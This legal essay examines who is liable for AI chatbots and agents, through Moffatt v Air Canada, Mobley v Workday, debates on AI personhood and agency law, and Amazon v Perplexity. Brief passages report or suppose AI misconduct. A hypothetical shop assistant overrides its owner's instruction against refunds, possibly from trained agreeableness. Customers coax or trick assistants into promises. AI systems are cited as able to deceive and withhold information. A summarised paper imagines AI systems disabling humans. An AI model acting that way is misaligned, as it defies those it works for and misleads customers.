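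## Separate person or part of the website: Moffatt v Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a passenger relied on wrong information from the chatbot on Air Canada's website. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that the airline was responsible for the chatbot's answers because the chatbot was part of the website. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal person responsible for its own actions.

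### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could still get the lower fare by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, where the published policy ruled out claims after the trip.

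Moffatt flew to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the refund on 17 November. The two sides were still exchanging emails in February 2023, when Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat. An airline representative then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

Christopher Rivers, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) alone, from written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to prove that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

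Most of this was easy to prove. A company that sells a service owes its customers a duty of care, and the airline's policy page contradicted the chatbot. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice at the full fare. Air Canada argued that the correct answer was elsewhere on its website, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another, or check one against the other. He dealt with negligence briefly, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate but not describing what would have been enough.

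Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (Rivers made two $10 slips in his arithmetic, both in the airline's favour. On his own figures, the damages should have been $670.88.)

### What the airline argued

The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's own. He records that Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". Later accounts often drop the words "in effect". For example, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a commentary by the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024), describes the tribunal as rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

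The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person. Call-centre workers are separate legal persons, but their airline is still normally liable for what they carelessly tell customers in the course of their work. A business can also be bound by promises that its representative only appeared to have authority to make, though Rivers did not need that rule. To escape liability, Air Canada would have had to show that the chatbot was independent of it, like an outside travel agent, which is very hard to argue when the chatbot is on the airline's own website.

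Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have selected its replies from text that employees had written. Sookman calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed automated tools. If this chatbot was also pre-programmed, the decision may have been an even smaller step.

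The ruling is weaker authority than its fame suggests, because it does not bind other courts and Air Canada prepared its case poorly. The airline relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but did not file the relevant part, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. A company that produced suitable terms and evidence of how it had tested its chatbot would have a better chance of winning.

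### How far a chatbot resembles a page

Rivers held that it makes no difference whether information comes from "a static page or a chatbot". The comparison is good for deciding who is responsible, because the airline chose to put both on its site, benefits from both and can take both down, while the customer cannot see how either came to contain a mistake. The comparison also avoids the question of whether the chatbot meant what it told Moffatt.

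The comparison is less accurate for an assistant that composes its answers. A web page normally shows the same policy to everyone, and an employee can proofread it before publication. An assistant writes a new reply each time, so nobody at the company can read all its answers in advance. Two customers who ask about the same refund may get different rules because they phrased the question differently or because replies vary randomly.

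Correcting an assistant's mistake also differs from correcting a web page. Once an employee has changed a sentence on a page, the old sentence is gone. If the company adds the right refund rule to its assistant's instructions, it still has to test whether the assistant follows them when, for example, a customer insists that a colleague got a refund last week.

A chatbot's answer is also harder to prove than the text of a web page. A customer who relied on a page can often find an archived copy or ask other customers what they saw. Moffatt had a screenshot of what the chatbot wrote. Without one, the company may hold the only record of an answer composed for a single customer.

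A customer may also have better reason to trust an assistant than a page, because the assistant has apparently considered their situation. But an assistant, unlike a page, can be manipulated by customers. Someone who spends twenty messages coaxing it into promising a free flight has not reasonably relied on the promise. The existing requirement of reasonable reliance should deal with most of these cases, provided the tribunal sees the whole conversation.

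### Reasonable care when nobody wrote the sentence

Rivers wrote that Air Canada is responsible for all the information on its website, and he also found that it had been careless. For a static page, these amount to nearly the same thing. If the page has the wrong refund rule, somebody wrote it or failed to update it, so the error is good evidence of carelessness. But an assistant can give a false answer even when everyone at the company was careful, and then it matters whether the company is responsible for every false answer or only for those caused by its carelessness.

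Courts deciding what care is reasonable generally weigh the likelihood and size of the harm against the cost of preventing it. Suppose an airline's assistant answers 50,000 refund questions a year and gets 100 wrong, and each mistake costs a customer $650. For $10,000, the airline could have the assistant show a fixed, approved text whenever someone asks about refunds, which would prevent 80 of the mistakes and save customers $52,000. An airline that didn't do this would probably be negligent.

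The other 20 mistakes, perhaps from questions that the assistant did not recognise as being about refunds, would still cost customers $13,000. An employee could read every reply before it went out, but at three minutes each this would take 2,500 hours and cost $75,000 at $30 an hour. Negligence law would probably not require that, so the 20 customers would have no claim, although they had relied on the airline's website as Moffatt did. If the airline were responsible for every answer, it would pay them $13,000 and could treat the money as a cost of using the assistant.

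These numbers are invented, but they indicate where a business can take care. It can test the assistant before launch and after each update, limit what the assistant may answer in its own words, and monitor the conversations. Limits are especially valuable for prices, deadlines and refund rules, because the business already has a correct text for these and gains little from having an assistant rephrase it.

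How much care is reasonable also depends on what the company knows. Air Canada knew about the false refund rule by February 2023 at the latest. If the chatbot had given another passenger the same answer that summer, the airline would have struggled to call the mistake unavoidable. A general warning that the assistant "may make mistakes" is a weaker precaution, because it leaves customers to do the double-checking that Rivers thought they should not have to do.

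### Closing off "the AI did it"

Some legislatures have since ruled out the defence that Rivers thought he saw in *Moffatt*. The Utah Code's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), the state's first such provision, took effect less than three months after the decision. Its replacement, the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), applies to the statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces. A company accused of breaking one of them cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the illegal statement, carried out the illegal act or helped with the violation.

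Utah defines generative AI partly by its "non-scripted outputs", so the statute covers the kind of assistant that least resembles a static page. The current definition also requires that the system be designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer, which might exclude software that sets prices without conversing with consumers. A business that clearly tells customers they are talking to AI is protected from penalties for failing to disclose it, but has no protection if the AI misleads them.

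California's AB 316 is wider in one way, since it covers civil claims generally. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system has not been able to argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Maggy Krell, the state assembly member who wrote the bill, was thinking of much worse harm than a lost refund. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she refers to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

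AB 316 is narrow because the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted when it considered the bill that California already made people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and AB 316 does not replace that standard with strict liability. The statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A deployer can still blame the developer, for example, but it has to identify a person or company that a court could order to pay.

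A company cannot argue in a Californian court that its assistant acted autonomously, but it may argue that nobody could have predicted what the assistant would do. This may prove troublesome, because the two arguments can rest on much the same evidence. The foreseeability defence should rarely succeed for false answers, since a business can predict that an assistant will sometimes make things up, even if it can't predict the exact sentence. The defence is more plausible when an AI agent does something of a kind its developer and deployer had never seen.

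The Dutch consumer and privacy regulators have concentrated on what businesses must do in advance. In October 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP and ACM* (2025) called on organisations to ensure their chatbots do not give incorrect, evasive or misleading information. The ACM, the consumer regulator, asked the public for its experiences the following spring, and the two regulators published draft guidance on 30 November 2026. According to Nieuws.nl's *ACM* (2026), they had found that service often falls short, with people getting wrong answers or never reaching an employee. They are particularly worried about people in debt who ask about a bill or a benefit, because their problems can grow while they wait for a clear answer.

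Under the draft's five principles, people must know from the start that they are dealing with a chatbot, everyone must be able to use it, its information must be correct, a staff member must be available when it cannot help, and the organisation must test it regularly for errors, data leaks and discrimination. Robinson (2026), in *Dutch regulators draft chatbot guidance*, reports that the regulators consider even a label such as "virtual assistant" potentially confusing. The guidance does not cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, or chatbots that make serious decisions about people, which are subject to stricter rules. It will not itself be law, and the consultation runs until 11 January 2027.

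According to the regulators, a business whose chatbot gives incorrect or misleading information may be committing an unfair commercial practice under the Dutch Civil Code. The same applies if the chatbot omits something essential and a consumer buys what they would otherwise not have bought, which is close to what happened to Moffatt. This approach focuses on what the consumer was told, so it matters less whether an employee wrote it. The requirement to test is also more useful to a business than Rivers's finding, because the business can test before anyone complains. Robinson adds that test logs and saved chats may become evidence in later disputes, which would help customers who did not take a screenshot.

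### The case for a separate person

Legislatures could still make AI systems legal persons, as they did with companies, but AI systems have no such status in English law. Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, starts from that premise in its statement on AI harms. The Taskforce concludes that people and businesses can be liable for those harms in a range of contexts.

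Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that nothing in the concept of a legal person excludes software. Companies are legal persons, though they have no body or feelings and act only through others. On this view, lawmakers have to decide whether the status would be useful, not whether a machine is enough like a human being. In the version closest to *Moffatt*, an assistant would have its own assets, as a Roman slave had the *peculium*, and a customer could sue the assistant and collect from those assets.

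The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, discussed legal personality for AI systems in *AI and the Law* (2025), a paper meant to prompt debate, not to propose reforms. The Commission is concerned about "liability gaps", where an AI system causes harm and no person or company is liable. Legal personality could fill these gaps, and Legal Futures reports that it might also encourage innovation by separating developers from liability. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes the Commission's view that current systems may not be advanced enough to justify the change, but that the pace of development might justify discussing it now.

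Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein give a different reason in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider future systems that have their own goals, some of which conflict with human goals. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue, they could trade with people, and both sides would have something to lose from a conflict. The argument depends on the gains from trade staying larger than whatever an AI system could get by force, which becomes doubtful if the system grows much more powerful than the people it trades with. The argument also gives little reason to make a customer-service assistant a legal person, since its goals come from the airline.

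### Persons that nobody can hold to account

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant oppose the idea in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), which they wrote while the European Union was considering making robots "electronic persons". They mainly worry that no one could hold such a person to account for violating people's rights, and that the humans behind it could use it to avoid liability. One of their precedents is the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that ran out of money in 1985. The English courts held that its creditors could not recover its debts from the member states, because the council was a separate legal person.

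The same could happen on a small scale with a chatbot. Suppose Air Canada had set up its chatbot as a separate person with a fund of $10,000. The fund would have covered Moffatt's claim. But if the chatbot had given 100 passengers the same wrong answer and each had lost $650, the fund would have covered less than a sixth of their $65,000 loss. This is a real danger with assistants, since one fault can affect many customers at once. Separate personhood might encourage developers to innovate, but it would leave most of these passengers' losses uncompensated.

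Limited companies create the same danger, and few people want to abolish them. But companies have public registers and accounts, their directors have duties, and courts can occasionally make the owners pay. An AI person would need comparable rules. It would also need a sanction that works, as the Law Commission acknowledges in Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. A fund alone would not be an effective sanction, since losing money gives an assistant no reason to take care.

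The Law Commission adds that an AI person would need some means of identification. In this case, it is unclear whether the person would be the underlying model, the airline's version of it, or the copy that answered Moffatt. It is also unclear whether a new assistant would owe the old one's debts if the airline switched to another developer's model.

A legislature that wants to guarantee compensation can require the deployer to carry insurance or keep a reserve, without creating a new legal person. That seems better for present assistants, because it compensates the customer without releasing from liability anyone who could have prevented the mistake. It would not address Salib and Goldstein's argument, which concerns what an AI system might do if it had nothing to lose.

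### US states that forbid AI personhood

Several US states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts Tennessee as a fourth, although The Regulatory Review still listed that state's bill as pending in June 2026. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March, and others were pending in June in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

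Oklahoma legislator Cody Maynard calls AI a man-made tool that should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Ohio's proposal is closer in aim to AB 316. Evans (2025) explains in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* that Representative Thaddeus Claggett wants to outlaw "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence, partly by barring AI from personhood.

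A ban is an indirect way to achieve this. Air Canada lost without one, and employers are liable for their human staff even though staff are legal persons. A ban stops courts from recognising an AI with no money to pay claims as a legal person, but it does not by itself make any company liable. California dealt with the defence directly, without having to settle what AI is.

Some of the bills also deny that AI can be conscious. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from personhood. Consciousness and legal personhood are separate questions, since a company is a legal person and nobody thinks it is conscious. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* argues that legislators cannot resolve the scientific question and should avoid a lasting decision on the legal one. A legislature can repeal its own statutes, and Utah replaced its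 first provision on generative AI after about a year, so The Regulatory Review overstates its objection that these laws close the question of personhood permanently.

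## Agent of the business: Mobley v Workday

A business that automates a task often buys the software from another company, and each company can then blame the other for a bad decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California is considering whether rejected job applicants can sue the software company as the employers' agent. Judge Rita Lin allowed that claim to go ahead in July 2024, for reasons she gave in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, and nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminates. (The case is unrelated to *Hill v. Workday*, in which a lawyer filed a fabricated citation.)

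### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday pages since 2017 and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

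Mobley alleges that the tools rely on biased training data and can infer race and age from details such as his 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. Workday denies wrongdoing. It says its tools assess qualifications and its customers control how they sort and reject applicants, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

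Mobley's main claim is for disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Lin dismissed his separate claim of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate. Disparate impact works well for claims about software because a court can compare outcomes without having to find intent.

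A hundred rejections in a row are a good reason to investigate but weak proof. The applicants cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had that chance of success, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be about 1 in 2,700. For competitive jobs with a 2% chance each, it would be about 13%. People with long runs of rejections are also the most likely to sue.

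### Taking part in the decision

The federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability apply to employers, and all three define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin followed appeals courts elsewhere in the country, which had held that an outside company counts as an agent when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as hiring. In one of those cases, a company administered pensions using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. The judges considered which function the employer had handed over and did not consider how the company calculated the payments. Lin reasoned that the company should not escape liability if it had instead sold the employer an automated system that made the same calculations.

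She distinguished software that takes part in a decision from software that carries one out. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet, discards everyone over 40 and emails the rejections, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider is the employer's agent, because the employer chose the criterion. On Mobley's account, Workday's tools do more than apply an employer's criteria "in a rote way", because they recommend some applicants and reject others.

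Lin also worried about a gap in the law. She asked Workday's lawyer about a software company that secretly designs a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer accepted that an applicant could not sue the employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew what the tool did. If the employer did not know and the software company were not an agent, nobody would be liable for the deliberate discrimination.

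Lin once referred to delegating work to "an automated agent", but she held that the agent was Workday, not the program it uses to do the work. Workday has contracts with the employers, money to pay damages and the ability to change the software.

Mobley had also compared Workday to an employment agency. That comparison failed, because agencies find workers for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself.

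The agent analogy works well here because it puts responsibility on a company that could have prevented the harm, and one faulty tool can affect applicants to many employers at once. Employers also remain liable for the decisions they delegate. See and Tyman (2024, *Mobley v. Workday*) consider the ruling significant for both employers and software companies.

But "taking part" is a matter of degree. Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. One recruiter may open only the strong matches, while another may ignore the ratings and read every application.

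The ruling is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI assistant. A recruiter who pastes in 50 CVs and asks for the best ten has handed over much the same task as Workday's customers did. But the assistant's developer may not know that anyone is using it for hiring, and the employer probably has not delegated any responsibility to the developer. Lin's reasoning about functions suggests that the developer could be liable, but her exception for ordinary software vendors suggests the opposite.

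### The case since 2024

In May 2025, Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group if they had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020. Workday had argued that it does not recommend anyone, because its system cannot reject an applicant unless the employer is involved. Lin replied in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that software can take part in a decision without making it alone. The standard for preliminary certification was low, and the order mainly let Mobley notify other applicants of the case. More than 15,000 have since joined.

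Workday then argued that the federal age law protects employees but not applicants. Lin disagreed in March 2026, as HR Dive reports, though she dismissed some claims under California law and let the applicants try again. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing thinks the March order changed little. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling on the age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

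The revised California claims survived in June. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Lin held that under California law an agent is directly, not vicariously, liable for its own part in regulated activities, as the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

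Another judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it, according to the same firm's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. The applicants therefore have to measure any bias themselves.

In September the applicants asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that the disputed features came from two companies, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that any feature scored them. It argues that recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court could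 only judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

That last argument is serious, because an employer whose recruiters ignored the scores arguably never handed over any part of the decision. Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The applicants who gave these accounts had almost always failed, so their experiences could hardly differ between the two groups of employers. It would be strong evidence for Workday if older applicants in general fared equally well with both groups. Workday adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the available data do not include it. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

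### When is someone an agent?

Lin was interpreting the word "agent" in three statutes. Ordinary agency law, which judges developed over centuries, defines an agent more narrowly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, is the standard US summary of that law. It is not legislation, but courts often follow it. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so.

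Lin's approach differs most from ordinary agency law in how it treats control. An earlier appeals ruling had held that individual supervisors are not personally liable as agents, partly because their employers control them closely and will correct them. Lin thought Workday's customers had no such control over it, and treated this as a reason to make Workday separately liable. In ordinary agency law, a lack of control would suggest that Workday was not an agent.

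The Restatement's commentary says that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. It calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction unexpectedly. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting, compared software agents to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kolt (2025) replies in *Governing AI Agents* that descriptions of AI as a machine that simply follows its programming are out of date, because AI systems can now deceive people and withhold information. He is right about the technology, but the Restatement excludes programs because they are not persons, whether or not they are predictable.

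### A refund the instructions forbid

Even if an assistant is not a legal agent, agency rules may help decide who should bear a loss. Suppose an online bicycle shop uses an assistant built on another company's model. Under its public terms, the shop considers refunds after 30 days case by case, but it has privately instructed the assistant not to agree to any. On day 40, a customer asks to return a $600 bicycle. The assistant agrees, she pays $45 to send it back, and the shop refuses to refund her.

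A human clerk agrees to work for the shop and can refuse or resign. The assistant can do none of these in any legal sense, so the relationship fails the Restatement's definition of agency, which requires the agent's consent. The customer has little reason to care, just as she would not care whether a clerk's employment contract was valid.

The shop has only partial control over the assistant. It writes the instructions and can switch the assistant off, but the developer controls the model and may release an update that changes how the assistant follows the same instructions. Imperfect control does not by itself rule out agency. The Restatement's commentary, which Kolt quotes, accepts that no human agent is "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". This assistant is not one either, since it broke a clear instruction.

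An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has authorised and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. The shop forbade late refunds, so neither a clerk nor the assistant would have actual authority to agree to one. The answer would be less clear if the shop had said only to "keep customers happy". A court would ask what a clerk could reasonably have understood by that. It cannot question an assistant about its understanding in the same way, so it would have to decide what the words would mean to a reasonable person doing the assistant's job.

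Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent can bind a principal even by doing something forbidden, if the principal's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. A shop that puts a clerk behind the refunds desk cannot rely on a secret rule against refunds. This shop put the assistant on its refunds page, and its public terms left room for a late refund, so on this reasoning it owes the customer $600. Her claim would be much weaker if she had known about the instruction or had tricked the assistant by posing as the manager.

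This part of agency law suits assistants best because it depends on what the shop did and what the customer reasonably believed. A court could also reach the same result by treating the assistant's message as the shop's own. Most US states have adopted a model law called the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. It allows a contract to form between a person and an automated program, which it calls an "electronic agent", even if no human reviewed the exchange.

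Some businesses accept such losses voluntarily. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a company head who used AI for customer service, honoured the wrong prices it quoted, and kept testing the software to prevent more mistakes.

An agent must be loyal to the principal and act for the principal's benefit. If a clerk approved late refunds for friends, the shop could sue the clerk and recover any profit. An assistant has no friends to favour and no money to recover, but its behaviour can still reflect interests other than the shop's. Kolt cites research showing that models can be too ready to agree with users. The assistant may have granted the refund because the developer's training favoured agreeable answers. The developer may also have built in settings that the shop cannot see or change. If the training or settings caused the loss, the shop's best claim is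 probably under its contract with the developer, which may limit what the shop can recover.

**The duty to inform.** An agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts the principal would want to know, including the agent's own breaches. A clerk who had broken the refund rule should tell the manager. An assistant will do so only if someone has set it up to. Even then, Kolt explains that what an AI system "knows" and whether it reports this accurately are open scientific questions. A separate program that flags every reply mentioning a refund would serve the shop better, because it doesn't rely on the assistant to detect its own mistake.

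### What the shop knows about a chat nobody read

Agency law usually treats a principal as knowing what its agent learns in the course of the job. Suppose the customer also wrote that she was returning the bicycle because the front brake had failed twice. If she had told a clerk who handles returns, the law would generally treat the shop as knowing about the brake, even if the clerk told nobody. If the same brake fails a month later on another customer's bicycle and injures him, he may need to show that the shop knew of the danger.

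If the assistant is not an agent, it has no knowledge for the law to attribute to the shop. No employee read the chat, and the assistant may retain nothing from it for its next conversation. The shop could truthfully say that nobody there knew about the brake. Accepting this answer would reward businesses for replacing staff with software and leaving the chats unread.

The opposite rule, that the shop knows everything said in every chat, would be too harsh. With 50,000 chats a year, some warnings will be vague, mistaken or buried in a conversation about something else. An unread warning is better compared to an unopened letter. A business that invites customers to write should not benefit from leaving their letters unopened, though it may need a reasonable time to deal with them.

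A court could therefore ask what a careful business would have found in its records. The shop can search 50,000 chats for the word "brake" far more easily than it could ask every clerk what customers had said that year. So although using software makes it harder to argue that the shop knew what customers had said, it makes it easier to argue that the shop should have known.

### Who pays when the agent is software

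A human agent is usually liable for their own wrongs even when acting for someone else. If a clerk negligently injures a customer, the customer can sue both the clerk and the shop. An agent who claims authority they don't have may also owe compensation to the person they misled. If an agent causes a loss by disobeying instructions, the principal can often recover it from the agent.

The bicycle shop can recover nothing from its assistant, which has no assets and cannot promise to cover anyone's losses. This matters less than it may seem, because employers seldom sue clerks and few clerks could pay much. If the assistant agreed to 200 such refunds before anyone noticed, the shop would owe $120,000, which it would be unlikely to recover from a clerk either. The shop loses more because the assistant has no job to fear for. A clerk worried about dismissal would probably have asked a manager well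 before the two-hundredth refund.

Unlike the bicycle shop's assistant, Workday can pay damages, buy insurance and agree in its contracts to cover its customers' losses. The prospect of a large award also gives it a reason to change its tools. Agency law works in *Mobley* largely because a company fills the agent's role.

### How far to take the comparison

Legal scholars disagree about how much of this law to apply to AI. Kolt uses it to identify problems, alongside economists' work on how employers and investors manage people who know more than they do. He doubts that the usual remedies will be enough, because rewards and penalties, monitoring and enforcement may all work badly on systems that act very fast, on a large scale and for reasons nobody can interpret. He therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents more visible and settle who is liable for them.

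Desai and Riedl would apply agency law "only by analogy". They treat it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for engineering solutions. Many of these use APIs, the interfaces through which one program makes requests of another. For example, the bicycle shop's payment system could reject any refund after day 30, whatever the assistant had told the customer. This is more reliable than an instruction to the assistant, but it would stop only the payment. The customer would still have the assistant's promise, and perhaps a good claim to the money, so the shop would also need to check the message before she saw it.

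Desai and Riedl point out that computer science's theory of agents has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty, and they want developers to train AI agents to be loyal. They also criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting the outsiders who deal with agents. The refund example supports this criticism, since the customer never chose the assistant and cannot see its instructions. An assistant loyal to the business might even treat her worse, by refusing refunds she was owed.

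*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, addresses legal rules that depend on intent, which are hard to apply if software has none. As Kolt summarises their argument, the law can ascribe intentions to AI systems and judge their behaviour by objective standards. Desai and Riedl object that this language makes software sound human and could encourage courts to grant it legal personality, which would shield the people behind it. But they acknowledge that Ayres and Balkin accept that software has no intentions and that the main question is which people should be responsible, so the disagreement is partly about wording. An objective standard would be most useful for wrongs such as defamation, where the speaker's state of mind can matter, and would add less to a disparate impact claim like Mobley's.

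Other scholars propose a category between tool and person. Anat Lior (2020) would treat AI systems as agents to make the people or companies behind them strictly liable. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis, who co-wrote the 2017 paper against electronic persons, would treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially controls and benefits from it. The company would then be liable for harm the algorithm caused as if a human employee had caused it. This would extend vicarious liability to software without giving the software rights or a separate fund.

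Diamantis's test is easiest to apply when one company builds an algorithm and uses it on its own customers. In the bicycle shop example, the shop and the developer both have some control over the assistant and both profit from it. The same is true of Workday and the employers that use its screening tools. If both companies count as the algorithm's employer, the injured person can sue both, but the companies still need a rule for dividing the cost between them.

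## Agent of the user: Amazon v Perplexity

Workday's software works for employers, but consumers now have AI agents too, and some businesses refuse to deal with them. On 4 November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over the assistant in its web browser, Comet. The assistant can shop on Amazon while logged in to a customer's account, which it did with customers' permission but without Amazon's.

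Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon's terms restrict AI agents to the public parts of its site and require them to identify themselves, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent can identify itself through its user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends with each request. Perplexity declined to label visits by Comet's assistant, and Amazon complained that it could not tell them from a person's.

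Perplexity argues that the assistant acts for the customer and so has the customer's permissions. Amazon sees an outside company's software entering without Amazon's consent. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser feature, the one in Apple's Safari that fills in an address and card details at checkout. Amazon likened it to a person, replying that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

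### Permission from the customer, permission from the site

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar Californian statute. The federal act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A victim who loses at least $5,000 within a year can also sue.

The dispute is partly about whose authorisation counts. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dealt with a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Facebook users had let Power into their accounts, but Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable for carrying on. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box. The borrower needs the friend's permission to open the box and the bank's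 permission to enter the building. (The borrower in their example brings a shotgun, which makes it easier to side with the bank.)

Judge Maxine Chesney applied *Power Ventures* to Comet on 9 March 2026 and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while the case continues. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) quotes her finding of "strong evidence" for Amazon. Amazon had withdrawn its permission, and a customer's permission could not replace it. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of the store and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order about a week later, so it had little if any practical effect.

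### Why the Ninth Circuit disagreed

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, Stockopedia reports.

On 4 August, Tung and two other judges cancelled the injunction, holding that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The act punishes "whoever" gains access, a word that does not cover software.

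That leaves open whose tool the assistant is, because the word "whoever" covers companies as well as people. The court answered this by looking at how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's computer and requests each page from Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the page. On the evidence the judges had, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

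On this account, Perplexity is like a friend on the phone who tells a shopper which aisle to try without entering the shop. But the shopper decides whether to take each step, whereas a Comet user may be doing something else while the software follows Perplexity's instructions.

The judges also worried that users might commit a crime by shopping with an AI browser if courts read the act as Amazon wanted. US courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, even in a civil case.

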